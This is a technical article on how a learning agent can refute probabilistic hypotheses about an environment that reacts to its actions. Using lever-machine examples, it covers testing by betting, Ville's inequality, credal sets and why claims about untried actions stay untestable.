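# Refuting hypotheses about environments that respond to the agent's own actions

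## Agents, environments and the rule for refuting a probabilistic hypothesis

An agent that learns by acting uses hypotheses about its environment, which are rules that give the probability of each possible observation after each possible action. Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, is about such agents, but the methods for testing their hypotheses come from statistics. These methods fit imperfectly because statisticians usually test a hypothesis on data that do not depend on what anyone believes, whereas an agent sees only what follows from its own actions, which it often chooses using the hypothesis being tested.

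A machine has two levers, A and B, and each pull pays either 1 or nothing. A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9. Under an agent's hypothesis, H, A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The agent wants money and trusts H, so it pulls A. A pays about six times in ten, as H predicts, so the agent keeps pulling it forever. H is badly wrong about B, but the agent never observes anything that counts against H. The primer *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes the same risk for a hungry bird at a feeder with three levers. If the bird always steps on whichever lever has looked best so far, it can stay with a poor one indefinitely.

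### Histories, policies and environments

In each round the agent takes an action and then receives an observation, and the history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. After two rounds at the machine, the history might be "A, paid; A, blank". Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines both the agent's policy and the environment as functions of the history. The policy gives the probability π(a | h) of each possible next action a after history h. The environment gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each possible next observation o after history h and action a. H is a candidate for the environment and has the same form as μ, but it is wrong.

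On the two-lever machine, μ does not depend on the past: B gives a reward with probability 0.9 however many times the agent has pulled it. Leike calls an environment whose reward depends only on the latest action a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The general definition also allows environments that depend on the past, such as the primer's example of a lever that always releases seeds unless the bird's previous step was on the same lever, in which case it releases them half the time.

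Neither function alone gives the probability of a history, since the environment provides no probabilities for actions and the policy provides none for observations. Together they determine exactly one distribution over histories. Begin with the empty history h₀, write hₖ for the history after round k, and multiply the probability of each action and each observation as it comes:

P(a₁o₁ … aₙoₙ) = π(a₁ | h₀) · μ(o₁ | h₀, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · μ(o₂ | h₁, a₂) · … · π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁) · μ(oₙ | hₙ₋₁, aₙ)

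If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first lever, then stays with a lever that has just paid and switches from one that has not, the history "B, paid; B, paid" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.405 on the real machine. Under H, the same policy gives this history probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the agent always pulls A, the history has probability zero in both cases because the agent has zero probability of pulling B first, so H is not refuted.

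Most of the theory of statistical testing was developed for a simpler case. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) defines a theory as a function that takes the outcomes so far and returns probabilities for the next one. The probability of a whole sequence is again a product, but only of forecasts, with no factors for actions. This suits a passive environment, one whose outcomes don't depend on what the agent does. It will rain or not tomorrow whatever a person who doubts the weather forecaster does, so every forecast for tomorrow can be checked against what happens. The two-lever machine is a reactive environment, meaning that its observations depend on the agent's actions. Each round shows the outcome for the lever the agent pulled, but gives no outcome to compare with the prediction for the other lever.

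### Refutation by improbable events

A deterministic environment gives probability 1 to a single observation each time, so, as Leike points out, one observation that differs from the predicted one is enough to refute it. But H gives a positive probability to every finite run of payments and blanks, on either lever, so no run contradicts it outright. Olszewski and Sandroni quote Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of science, as admitting that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification".

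Statisticians overcome this with Cournot's principle. Before the data arrive, the tester names an event that has a very small probability α under the hypothesis, and counts its occurrence as evidence against the hypothesis. The evidence is stronger when α is smaller, so *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) scores a successful test at 1/α.

The rule works only if the event is named beforehand. After a hundred pulls of A, the agent has a particular record of payments and blanks, and under H no such record has a probability above 0.6¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²². An improbable event therefore occurs whatever the agent observes, and its occurrence is not evidence against H. To test H fairly, the agent would name in advance an event such as "the first two pulls of B both pay", which has a probability of 0.01 under H and 0.81 on the real machine.

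### Betting against a hypothesis

A test of this sort is equivalent to a bet. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and returns 100 if the first two pulls of B both pay, and nothing otherwise. Under H the expected return is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so anyone who holds H must regard the price as fair. If both pulls pay, the buyer has multiplied the stake by 100, which is the score 1/α again. Shafer treats Cournot's principle as a special case of a broader one. In the broader principle, a tester bets against a forecaster, starting with one unit of money and never risking more, and discredits the forecaster in proportion to the money the tester has at the end.

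In the general game, a bettor starts with wealth 1. Before each observation, the bettor assigns a nonnegative payoff to every value it might take, with an expected payoff of at most 1 under the hypothesis. The bettor stakes all their wealth, which is then multiplied by the payoff for the observed value. To sit a round out, the bettor assigns a payoff of 1 to every value. The bettor can go broke but never owe money, and nobody may add funds. A bettor who chose a strategy in advance refutes the hypothesis at level α when their wealth reaches 1/α.

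For now, suppose someone else pulls lever B in every round, so the bettor only sees a sequence of payments and blanks. A bettor who suspects that the true probability of a payment is 0.9 can set the payoff at 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a payment and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for a blank. This bet is fair under H, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. Two payments in a row raise the bettor's wealth from 1 to 81, above the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05.

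These payoffs are likelihood ratios, the probability of the observation under a rival hypothesis divided by its probability under H. Every fair bet has this form. If you multiply each payoff by the probability that H gives to the observation, the products are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, which is the rival. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proves this and calls the rival the alternative implied by the bet. Choosing a bet is therefore equivalent, at least for the purposes of the test, to choosing a rival to H.

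The ticket that returns 100 does better than the likelihood ratio when both pulls pay. If either pull fails, which happens on the real machine with probability 0.19, the bettor's wealth falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this betting the farm and recommend strategies that avoid it. With the likelihood ratio, a blank on the first pull reduces the wealth to 1/9, and three payments in a row then raise it to 81.

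### How often a true hypothesis fails the test

Ville's inequality limits the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches the threshold of 1/α is at most α, no matter how long the game lasts or what strategy the bettor follows.

For the proof, suppose the bettor stops when wealth first reaches 1/α and keeps the money from then on, which the rules allow. Under the hypothesis, no round has an expected payoff above 1, so expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1. Wealth is at least 1/α if the bettor has stopped by round n and at least zero otherwise, so expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of having stopped. That probability is therefore at most α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for an endless game.

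By the inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that this bettor's wealth reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can name this event in advance, so Cournot's principle applies to it.

The chance of a false refutation is usually lower than α. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the amount by which wealth overshoots the threshold when it crosses, the expected losses on bets at unfavourable odds, and the wealth still held by bettors who never cross. On lever B the whole gap comes from overshoot. The wealth moves by factors of 9, so it crosses the threshold of 20 by jumping from 9 to 81. If H were true, the probability of ever reaching 81 would be (0.1/0.9)² = 1/81, or about 0.012, compared with the 0.05 allowed by the inequality. On the real machine the wealth is certain to reach 81 eventually.

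Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth the bettor ever reaches, so a refutation at level α stands even if the bettor plays on and loses. But Shafer accepts only the final wealth as a measure of the strength of the evidence, and gives the earlier peak the lesser standing of a p-value. A bettor also may not open many accounts and report only the lucky one. Someone who puts 1 into each of twenty bets, loses nineteen and multiplies the last by 20 has turned 20 into 20, for a total score of 1.

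### Sets of probabilities

H gives one probability for each lever, but often nobody knows enough to do that. A mechanic who has seen the inside of the machine might know that A pays with probability 0.6, but know only that B's probability of paying never falls below 0.7. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, represent such knowledge by a credal set, a nonempty set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of any two of its distributions). When the only possible observations are "paid" and "blank", a credal set is a closed interval of probabilities of paying. A partial hypothesis gives a credal set in place of a single distribution for some or all actions. The mechanic's partial hypothesis gives the single probability 0.6 for A and the interval from 0.7 to 1 for B.

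The probability of a payout can change from pull to pull within the interval, rather than staying fixed at an unknown value. In the game that Kosoy and Pathak study, the agent pulls a lever, then an adversary picks any distribution in the credal set for that lever, and the observation is drawn from that distribution. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), the adversary is Nature, and its pick may depend on the whole history. The mechanic would still be right if B paid every time for a month and then seven times in ten for a year.

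Betting carries over with one change, which Ramdas and colleagues build into their rules. The expected payoff must be at most 1 under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. Against the mechanic, a bettor may pay 1 for a ticket that returns 1/0.3, about 3.3, when B gives a blank. The ticket is fair if Nature picks 0.7 and loses money on average if Nature picks anything higher. The bettor cannot profit by betting on payments, since Nature may make a payment certain, and a ticket on a certainty can return no more than its price. The proof of Ville's inequality still holds, because it requires only that the expected payoff be at most 1.

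### Regret

A learning agent usually aims for reward more than for true hypotheses. Its regret is the reward obtainable by an agent who knew the true hypothesis, minus the reward that the learning agent obtained. At the two-lever machine, an informed agent pulls B and expects a reward of 0.9 per pull. The agent that trusts H expects 0.6, so its regret grows by 0.3 per pull and reaches 300 after a thousand pulls. In environments with memory, regret has to be measured against the best policy rather than the best single action, since the best action may change with the history.

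When the true hypothesis is partial, the informed agent still does not know what Nature will pick. Kosoy and Pathak therefore value each lever at its lowest expected reward over the credal set and let V* be the highest of these values. Regret over T rounds is T · V* minus the expected total reward. If the mechanic's hypothesis is true, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.7, so V* is 0.7 and an agent that always pulls A has a regret of 0.1 a pull. If Nature makes B pay with probability 0.9, an agent that always pulls B has a regret of −0.2 a pull. Regret cannot be negative when the hypothesis gives a single distribution for each action, because no agent can then expect to do better than the informed agent.

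Learning theorists want an agent's average regret per round to tend to zero. The average regret of the agent that trusts H stays at 0.3 however long it plays. If it pulled B ten times against its own judgment, it would expect under H to lose 0.5 on each pull, or 5 in total, and the effect of that loss on the average would tend to zero as the run grew longer. This calculation works because no pull on this machine does lasting harm.

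## Betting against a hypothesis while the agent chooses the actions

So far someone else has pulled lever B in every round, and the bettor has only had to consider payments and blanks. An agent that learns by acting chooses which lever to pull, for reasons the bettor may not know. The betting game still works if we add one rule, that the bettor waits to see each action before betting.

### One round

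Write h for the history so far. The agent takes an action a. The bettor sees it and then names a nonnegative payoff S(o) for each possible observation o. As before, the expected payoff under H may not exceed 1, but the bettor now works it out from the probabilities that H gives for the action just taken:

Σₒ H(o | h, a) · S(o) ≤ 1

Then the observation arrives and settles the bet, and the bettor's wealth changes by the factor S(o).

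When the agent pulls B, the bettor can use the earlier payoffs against H, which are 9 for a payment and 1/9 for a blank. When the agent pulls A, a bettor who doesn't dispute H's prediction for A can set both payoffs at 1. If the agent pulls A, B, A, B and B pays both times, the bettor's wealth after each round is 1, 9, 9 and 81.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* describes a game in which a signal arrives before each bet and the odds may depend on all the signals and outcomes so far. Here the agent's action is the signal. Statisticians have usually treated such signals as if they were constants known before the experiment began. The betting game doesn't need this assumption, which would be absurd for an agent whose next action depends on its last observation.

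*Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) studies the same problem for a drug company that can give a treatment at several doses. Each patient gets one dose, and nobody learns how another dose would have affected that patient.

### Why the policy drops out

Suppose the bettor has a rival environment R in mind and always uses the likelihood ratio R(o | h, a) / H(o | h, a) as the payoff. After n rounds the bettor's wealth is

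Wₙ = ∏ₖ R(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ) / H(oₖ | hₖ₋₁, aₖ)

Wₙ equals the probability of the whole history under R divided by its probability under H, with the agent following its policy π in both cases. Each probability is a product of policy factors and environment factors. The policy factors π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) are the same in both products, so they cancel, and the bettor can compute Wₙ without knowing π. For the agent that tossed a coin for its first lever, the history "B, paid; B, paid" had probability 0.405 on the real machine and 0.005 under H, a ratio of 81. For an agent that always pulls B, the two probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, and the ratio is again 81.

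The bettor also needs a guarantee that a true hypothesis is unlikely to fail, and for that it is enough to show that wealth is a martingale under H. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Suppose H is true, the history is h, and the agent has just taken action a. The bettor's expected wealth after the observation is

Wₙ · Σₒ H(o | h, a) · S(o)

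which equals Wₙ if the bet is fair. This holds for every action the agent might have taken. Before the agent acts, the bettor's expected wealth is an average of these numbers, with the weights π(a | h). All of them equal Wₙ, so their average equals Wₙ too, whatever the weights. If some bets are worse than fair, the average is at most Wₙ, and wealth is a supermartingale. The proof of Ville's inequality uses nothing more, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is still at most α.

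Sandoval and colleagues prove this for bandits whose results are independent from round to round, and for any rule that picks the next arm from past data. They conclude that adaptive choice adds no real difficulty to controlling false refutations. The hard part is choosing arms that produce evidence quickly.

### What the agent may do

π can be any function of the history, so the agent may, for example, pull B only after two blanks on A, or only while the bettor's wealth is above 5.

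The agent may also stop at any time. With ordinary significance tests, looking at the data before deciding whether to collect more makes a false refutation more likely. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this. In the betting game, stopping is equivalent to betting nothing in every later round, so the guarantee still holds.

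The agent can even be the bettor, choosing an action and, before the observation comes, a payoff to go with it. Sandoval and colleagues compare this to a gambler who picks which game to play before placing a stake. The gambler doesn't need a complete plan. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, a weather forecaster decides on a whim each day whether to forecast the rainfall or the temperature at ten in the morning, and a doubter can bet against whatever forecast appears, provided they declare each bet before the outcome.

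The proof assumes that H's probabilities hold given the history and the action. Suppose B pays in one round out of ten, but a friend who can see inside the machine signals to the agent when a payment is due, and the agent pulls B only then. Every pull of B then pays, and the bettor's wealth grows ninefold each time. H is false for this agent because a payment after a pull of B has probability 1, not 0.1. To rule out such cases, Sandoval and colleagues let the choice of arm depend only on results that the experimenter has already seen.

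### No odds on the actions

Being good at predicting the agent cannot give a bettor evidence against H, because H assigns no probabilities to actions. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and returns 2 if the agent pulls A and nothing if it pulls B. The ticket is fair if the agent chooses by tossing a coin. If the agent always pulls A, a bettor who starts with 1 and spends everything on the ticket each round has 32 after five rounds, even if H is true. The bettor has refuted the claim that the agent tosses a coin but has learned nothing about the machine. The rules exclude this ticket because, once the agent has pulled A, it returns 2 whatever the observation, so its expected return under H is 2, which is more than it costs.

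The bettor can still find out which of H's claims is wrong. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) gives every arm its own account, which starts at 1 and changes only when the agent pulls that arm. After the run A, B, A, B with two payments from B, B's account holds 81 and A's holds 1. Because the two accounts started with two units in total, the fair score against H as a whole is their average, (81 + 1)/2 = 41.

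### How fast wealth grows

The guarantee limits how often a true hypothesis is rejected, but not how long it takes to reject a false one. Each round multiplies the bettor's wealth by the bet's payoff, so the logarithm of wealth is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Bettors therefore judge a bet by the expected logarithm of its payoff, a criterion that John L. Kelly, Jr. made famous in 1956.

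Suppose the real distribution of observations after some action is q, the hypothesis gives p, and the bettor uses a rival r, so that the payoff is r(o)/p(o). The expected logarithm splits into two parts:

Σₒ q(o) ln[r(o)/p(o)] = Σₒ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o)] − Σₒ q(o) ln[q(o)/r(o)]

Each sum on the right is a relative entropy. The relative entropy D(q‖p) is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio q/p when the observations come from q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q = p. The bettor therefore does best by choosing r = q, which makes log-wealth grow by D(q‖p) per round on average. Choosing any other rival r reduces this average growth by D(q‖r).

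Take a new hypothesis, the coin hypothesis, under which A pays with probability 0.5. (It has the right probability for B.) On the real machine A pays with probability 0.6. The best payoffs are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a payment and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a blank, and log-wealth grows per pull of A by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats

or about 2% a pull. To reach 20, log-wealth must reach ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 149 pulls at the average rate. Another 149 pulls take it to 400.

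After 149 pulls, the standard deviation of log-wealth is about 2.4, nearly as large as its mean, so roughly two runs in three end with a wealth between 1.8 and 230. The expected number of pulls needed to reach a wealth of 20 equals the expected log-wealth at the crossing divided by the growth rate. Wealth can overshoot 20 by a factor of at most 1.2, so the expected wait is between 149 and 158 pulls. Ramdas and colleagues note that, as α gets small, no other criterion for choosing bets gives a shorter expected wait when the rounds are independent.

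Other ways of betting on the same lever can ruin the bettor. To maximize expected wealth, a bettor stakes everything on a payment at each pull, with payoffs of 2 and 0. Expected wealth then grows by 20% a pull, against 4% for the bets above, but the probability of still having any money after ten pulls is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. A bettor who exaggerates the error and takes 0.9 as the rival sets payoffs of 1.8 and 0.2, and loses 0.29 nats a pull on average. This bettor goes broke even though the hypothesis is false, because 0.9 is further than 0.5 from the true probability of 0.6.

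A large error shows up much sooner. Under H, B pays with probability 0.1, but the real probability is 0.9, so each pull of B adds an average of 1.76 nats of evidence against H. Two payments in a row are enough to refute H at level 0.05.

All these rates are per pull of the lever in question. If f(a) is the share of rounds in which the agent takes action a, log-wealth grows per round by

Σₐ f(a) · D(μ(· | a) ‖ H(· | a))

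in an environment without memory. An agent that pulls A once in ten rounds makes the bettor wait about 1,490 rounds to refute the coin hypothesis. The agent's habits thus set the speed of the test and leave its validity alone, which is why the choice of action is a problem in its own right.

### Betting without knowing the truth

The bettor doesn't know that A pays with probability 0.6. For each arm, Sandoval and colleagues therefore use the universal portfolio, a method from the information theorist Thomas Cover. It spreads the initial wealth over all possible estimates e of the payment probability, and each portion is bet as if its own e were right. Against the coin hypothesis, the portion with estimate e is multiplied by 2e after a payment and by 2(1 − e) after a blank. Portions whose estimates fit the data grow, and the others shrink.

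Pooling the portions is the same as making one bet a round with the wealth-weighted average of the estimates. With the starting weights in Sandoval and colleagues' version, that average is (k + ½)/(m + 1) after k payments in m pulls. It is one half before the first pull, so the bettor stakes nothing, and 6.5/11, or about 0.59, after six payments in ten pulls.

On any sequence of results, this bettor's log-wealth after n pulls is at most ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 below that of a bettor using the best single estimate chosen with hindsight. Against the coin hypothesis, the shortfall could delay a typical refutation from pull 149 to about pull 328. That is a long delay for a small error, but the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of n, so the long-run growth rate stays at 0.020.

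### Bets against a credal set

A bet against a partial hypothesis, as before, must have an expected payoff of at most 1 under every member of the credal set.

For payments and blanks, De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, interpret the interval as a pair of prices. Suppose a ticket returns 1 if A pays, and a forecaster announces the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. The forecaster thereby commits to buying such tickets at 0.3 and selling them at 0.5. If A pays with probability 0.4, the bettor cannot gain on average by buying or selling at these prices. If A pays with probability 0.6, the bettor should buy at 0.5.

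Suppose the bettor has 1 and buys 0.4 of a ticket for 0.2. A blank leaves 0.8 and a payment gives 1.2, the same payoffs as against the coin hypothesis. If the probability of a payment is 0.5, the expected payoff is 1. If it is 0.3, the expected payoff is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.92. For any probability in between, the expected payoff is between 0.92 and 1, so the rules allow the bet. No allowed bet grows faster, because every bet allowed against the interval is also allowed against 0.5 alone. A bettor therefore refutes the interval [0.3, 0.5] exactly as fast as the single probability 0.5.

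The same reasoning gives the general rule, at least when there are finitely many possible observations. Let q be the truth and let p* be the member of the credal set with the smallest relative entropy D(q‖p*). The bettor sets the payoff at q(o)/p*(o). To see that the rules allow this, take any other member p and move a small fraction t of the way from p* towards it. The mixture (1 − t)p* + tp belongs to the set, because the set is convex, so it cannot be nearer to q than p* is. The rate at which the relative entropy changes at t = 0 therefore cannot be negative. That rate works out as

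1 − Σₒ p(o) · q(o)/p*(o)

so the expected payoff under p is at most 1. The best growth rate against a credal set is thus the relative entropy from the truth to its nearest member.

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) show in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* that a bet with the best growth exists against any set of distributions, convex or not, and that this bet is always a likelihood ratio against one representative. In general, the representative may lie outside the set, and its probabilities may add up to less than 1.

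This table gives the best bets against several hypotheses about lever A, which really pays with probability 0.6.

| Hypothesis about A | Nearest member | Payoff for a payment | Payoff for a blank | Growth per pull (nats) | Pulls to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.192 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 149 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 149 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.023 | 133 |
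| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

The interval from 0.4 to 0.7 contains the true value, 0.6. Every allowed bet has an expected payoff of at most 1 under 0.6, and the expected logarithm of a payoff never exceeds the logarithm of its expectation, so no bet can have positive growth. Someone may still refute this interval by luck, with probability at most α. No one can refute the interval from 0 to 1, even by luck, because no payoff against it can exceed 1.

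### Nature may change its choice

In every round, Nature may pick a new member of the credal set after seeing the agent's action and the bettor's payoffs. Suppose the hypothesis is that the probability of a payment lies in [0.3, 0.5]. An adversarial Nature can then choose 0.3 when the bettor bets on payments and 0.5 when the bettor bets on blanks.

The bettor's guarantee still holds. After any history and any action, the rules limit expected next wealth to at most Wₙ for every member Nature could pick. If Nature picks at random, averaging over its choices preserves this bound, as does averaging over the agent's possible actions. So wealth is a supermartingale under every agent policy and every strategy of Nature, and Ville's inequality applies.

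This strength has a drawback when the hypothesis is that Nature picks once and then sticks to its choice. Suppose someone claims that A pays with the same probability on every pull, without saying what it is. A machine that strictly alternates between payments and blanks plainly violates this claim. But the claim allows every probability from 0 to 1 before each pull, so no allowed payoff exceeds 1 and the bettor can never make money.

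*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result behind this. If wealth is a supermartingale under each of several distributions over whole sequences, it remains one when someone switches among those distributions as the results come in. Switching among constant probabilities can produce any distribution over sequences of payments and blanks, so a bettor with one account has no power against any such distribution.

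The remedy is to play a separate game against each possible constant probability, using the same observations, and to count only the account with the least money. A bettor might choose a rival hypothesis under which the first result is an even chance and each later result differs from the one before with probability 0.9. After eight strictly alternating results, the account against 0.5 has the least money, 61 times its starting stake, which is enough to refute the claim of a constant probability at level 0.05.

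When a partial hypothesis lets Nature switch probabilities, the remedy would be a mistake if its accounts covered only constant probabilities, because Nature could alternate between 0 and 1 and make a true hypothesis fail. A correct version would add nothing, since Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues show that when the set already includes all such switching, a single account can do at least as well as any valid combination of many.

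### Wealth when the hypothesis is true

Under a true hypothesis and fair bets, expected wealth stays at 1, but actual wealth usually doesn't. Suppose the coin hypothesis is true, A pays with probability 0.5, and the bettor keeps using the payoffs 1.2 and 0.8. Log-wealth then changes by ½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.020 per pull on average, so the bettor typically has about 0.05 left after 149 pulls and about a billionth after a thousand. Expected wealth is still 1 because a few very lucky runs reach enormous wealth.

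If the hypothesis is the interval [0.3, 0.5], the bettor may lose faster. With these payoffs, the bettor loses about 0.10 nats a pull when Nature always picks 0.3.

Ruin is harder to prove for a bettor whose stakes change with the data. The universal portfolio bets less and less when the frequency of payments settles near one half, and it is not obvious that such small bets add up to ruin. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) show that they do in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*. They study independent results between 0 and 1 and a hypothesis about their mean, a setting that includes our levers. A stake here is the number of tickets, positive or negative, that the bettor holds per unit of wealth. Unless the result is a certainty, wealth tends to zero if and only if the bettor loses everything on a single bet or the squares of the stakes have an infinite sum.

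The payoffs 1.2 and 0.8 come from a constant stake of 0.4, so the squared stakes have an infinite sum. Under a true hypothesis, the universal portfolio's stakes shrink roughly as 1/√n and their squares as 1/n, and the sum of 1/n still diverges, though slowly. Wealth then falls roughly as 1/√n, much more slowly than with constant stakes. Wang and colleagues prove that several other standard strategies go bankrupt too.

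A bettor can avoid ruin by holding cash. If they keep half their initial wealth in cash and spread the rest over various constant stakes, their wealth under a true hypothesis tends to half its initial value. Under a false hypothesis, holding the cash lowers log wealth by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Making up that loss against the coin hypothesis takes about 34 extra pulls when A pays with probability 0.6. Wang and colleagues show more generally that if a strategy guarantees that wealth will stay above some fixed floor, another strategy earns more whenever the original one is ahead. They leave open whether every good strategy must go bankrupt under a true hypothesis.

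Low wealth is weak support for the hypothesis. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* treats it as a reason to think the hypothesis describes the data better than the bettor's rival did, and to try a different bet next time. The bettor who used 0.9 as the rival on lever A ended up with little wealth even though the coin hypothesis was false.

Lost wealth also slows any later refutation, which matters when the agent's actions can change the machine. Suppose A pays with probability 0.5 for a thousand pulls, which loosen the lever so that it then pays with probability 0.6. A bettor who has used the payoffs 1.2 and 0.8 from the start needs a little over a thousand more pulls to return to a wealth of 1, and another 149 to reach 20. Someone who kept half their initial wealth in cash and starts betting it when the lever changes needs about 183 pulls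 after the change to reach 20.

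## Why claims about untried actions cannot be refuted

A bettor's wealth grows only when the agent takes an action whose results the hypothesis gets wrong. If the agent never takes such an action, neither a better betting strategy nor a longer game helps, because the agent would see the same things if the hypothesis were true.

### Environments that the agent cannot tell apart

Let μ and ν be two environments and π the agent's policy. Suppose μ(o | h, a) = ν(o | h, a) for every observation o, every history h that the agent reaches with positive probability in μ, and every action a that π then takes with positive probability. Then every history has the same probability in both environments when the agent follows π.

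To prove this, take any history of n rounds that has positive probability in μ. Its probability is a product of policy factors and environment factors. The policy factors are the same in μ and ν because the agent is the same, and the environment factors are the same because the agent can reach every earlier stage of the history and might take each of its actions. The history therefore has the same probability in both environments. Since the n-round histories that can occur in μ have total probability 1 in μ, they also have total probability 1 in ν, so a history that cannot occur in μ cannot occur in ν either.

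The converse also holds. If every history has the same probability in both environments, then dividing the probability of a history that ends in a and o by the probability of reaching a gives the same μ(o | h, a) and ν(o | h, a). An agent that follows π for ever can therefore learn how the environment behaves on the histories that π can produce, but nothing else about the environment.

Let ν be H and let μ be the real two-lever machine. They differ only in how often B pays, so an agent that always pulls A has the same distribution of histories under both. A bettor's wealth is a function of the history, so it also has the same distribution under both. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05 if H is true, so it is also at most 0.05 on the real machine, where H is false. No statistical test is more likely to reject H on the real machine than on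 a machine where H is true, because a test can use only the history.

A second bettor might play against the true description of the machine while the first plays against H. As long as the agent pulls A, the rules allow both bettors the same payoffs, so if they make the same bets, they have the same wealth after every round.

The condition concerns what the agent might do, which can differ from what it usually does. An agent that pulls B after two blanks in a row on A will eventually pull B, which puts H at risk of refutation, but an agent that pulls B only if B has already paid will never pull it.

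In an environment with memory, an agent can try every action and still leave claims untested. At the bird feeder, a lever is less reliable when the bird steps on it twice in a row. A bird that never does so can try every lever without finding this out, because it has left untried a combination of an action and the history before it. The proof covers this case, but it assumes that the environment responds to the actions taken and not to the policy itself.

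### How much evidence a history can contain

Most agents are less rigid than the one that always pulls A, and may pull B now and then by accident. A formula from the theory of bandits measures how much evidence such an agent produces. Write P_μ and P_H for the distributions of the whole n-round history on the real machine and under H, with the agent following the same policy in both, and N_a for the number of times the agent pulls lever a. Then

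D(P_μ ‖ P_H) = Σₐ E_μ[N_a] · D(μ(· | a) ‖ H(· | a))

The left side is the relative entropy between the two distributions of histories. Each term on the right is the expected number of pulls of a lever times the relative entropy for one pull of that lever.

The policy factors cancel in the likelihood ratio for the whole history, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per round, ln[μ(o | a)/H(o | a)]. Given that the agent has just pulled a, the expected value of this term is D(μ(· | a) ‖ H(· | a)). Summing these expected values over the rounds and grouping them by lever gives the formula.

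No bettor against H can have expected log-wealth greater than this sum. If we multiply a bettor's wealth after each possible history by the probability of that history under H, the products add up to at most 1, because expected wealth under H is at most 1. We can therefore treat them as a rival distribution over whole histories. The earlier argument about a single bet then applies to the whole game as one large bet. The best rival is the true distribution P_μ, which gives an expected log-wealth of D(P_μ ‖ P_H).

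Suppose an agent trusts H but pulls B by mistake with probability 0.001 in each round. In 1,000 rounds it pulls B once on average, which adds 1.76 nats to the bettor's expected log-wealth. The other 999 pulls add nothing, because H is right about A. Expected log-wealth therefore takes about 1,700 rounds to reach ln 20, or 3.00.

If the agent never pulls B, the term for B is zero no matter how wrong H is about B. A hypothesis that B can never give a reward, when it sometimes does, has infinite relative entropy from the truth, and a single reward from B would refute it. But an agent that only pulls A will never refute it, just as it will never refute H.

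The formula averages over histories, so it can give a large total even when many runs provide no evidence. An agent that picks its first lever by a coin toss and then always pulls that lever will pull B 50 times on average in a hundred rounds, for a total of 88 nats. But in half of all runs it never pulls B, and a bettor who uses the likelihood ratio ends those runs with exactly the 1 unit they started with.

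For environments with memory, the sum runs over rounds instead of levers:

D(P_μ ‖ P_H) = Σₖ E_μ[ D(μ(· | hₖ₋₁, aₖ) ‖ H(· | hₖ₋₁, aₖ)) ]

Suppose a hypothesis about the feeder is right except that it gives a repeated step a 0.9 chance of releasing seeds, when the real chance is 0.5. Each repeated step then provides, on average, 0.51 nats of evidence against the hypothesis. A thousand steps with ten repeats provide about 5.1 nats, but they provide none if the bird never repeats itself.

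When the hypothesis is partial, the ceiling uses, for each action, the relative entropy from the truth to the nearest member of the credal set. An action that the agent never takes also adds nothing to this ceiling.

### A seller, a controller and a government

Researchers in economics and control engineering found this problem independently. In economics, Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated pricing as a bandit problem in which a shop can charge each arriving customer one of two prices, without knowing how likely a customer is to buy at either. The shop weighs what it may learn from each customer against the profit it may lose, and discounts later profits. Rothschild proved that even a shop that does this optimally may settle permanently on the less profitable price. A run of lost sales at the better price can lower the shop's estimate of how well that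 price sells until trying it again no longer seems worth the expected loss in profit. The shop then charges only the other price and gets no data that could raise the estimate.

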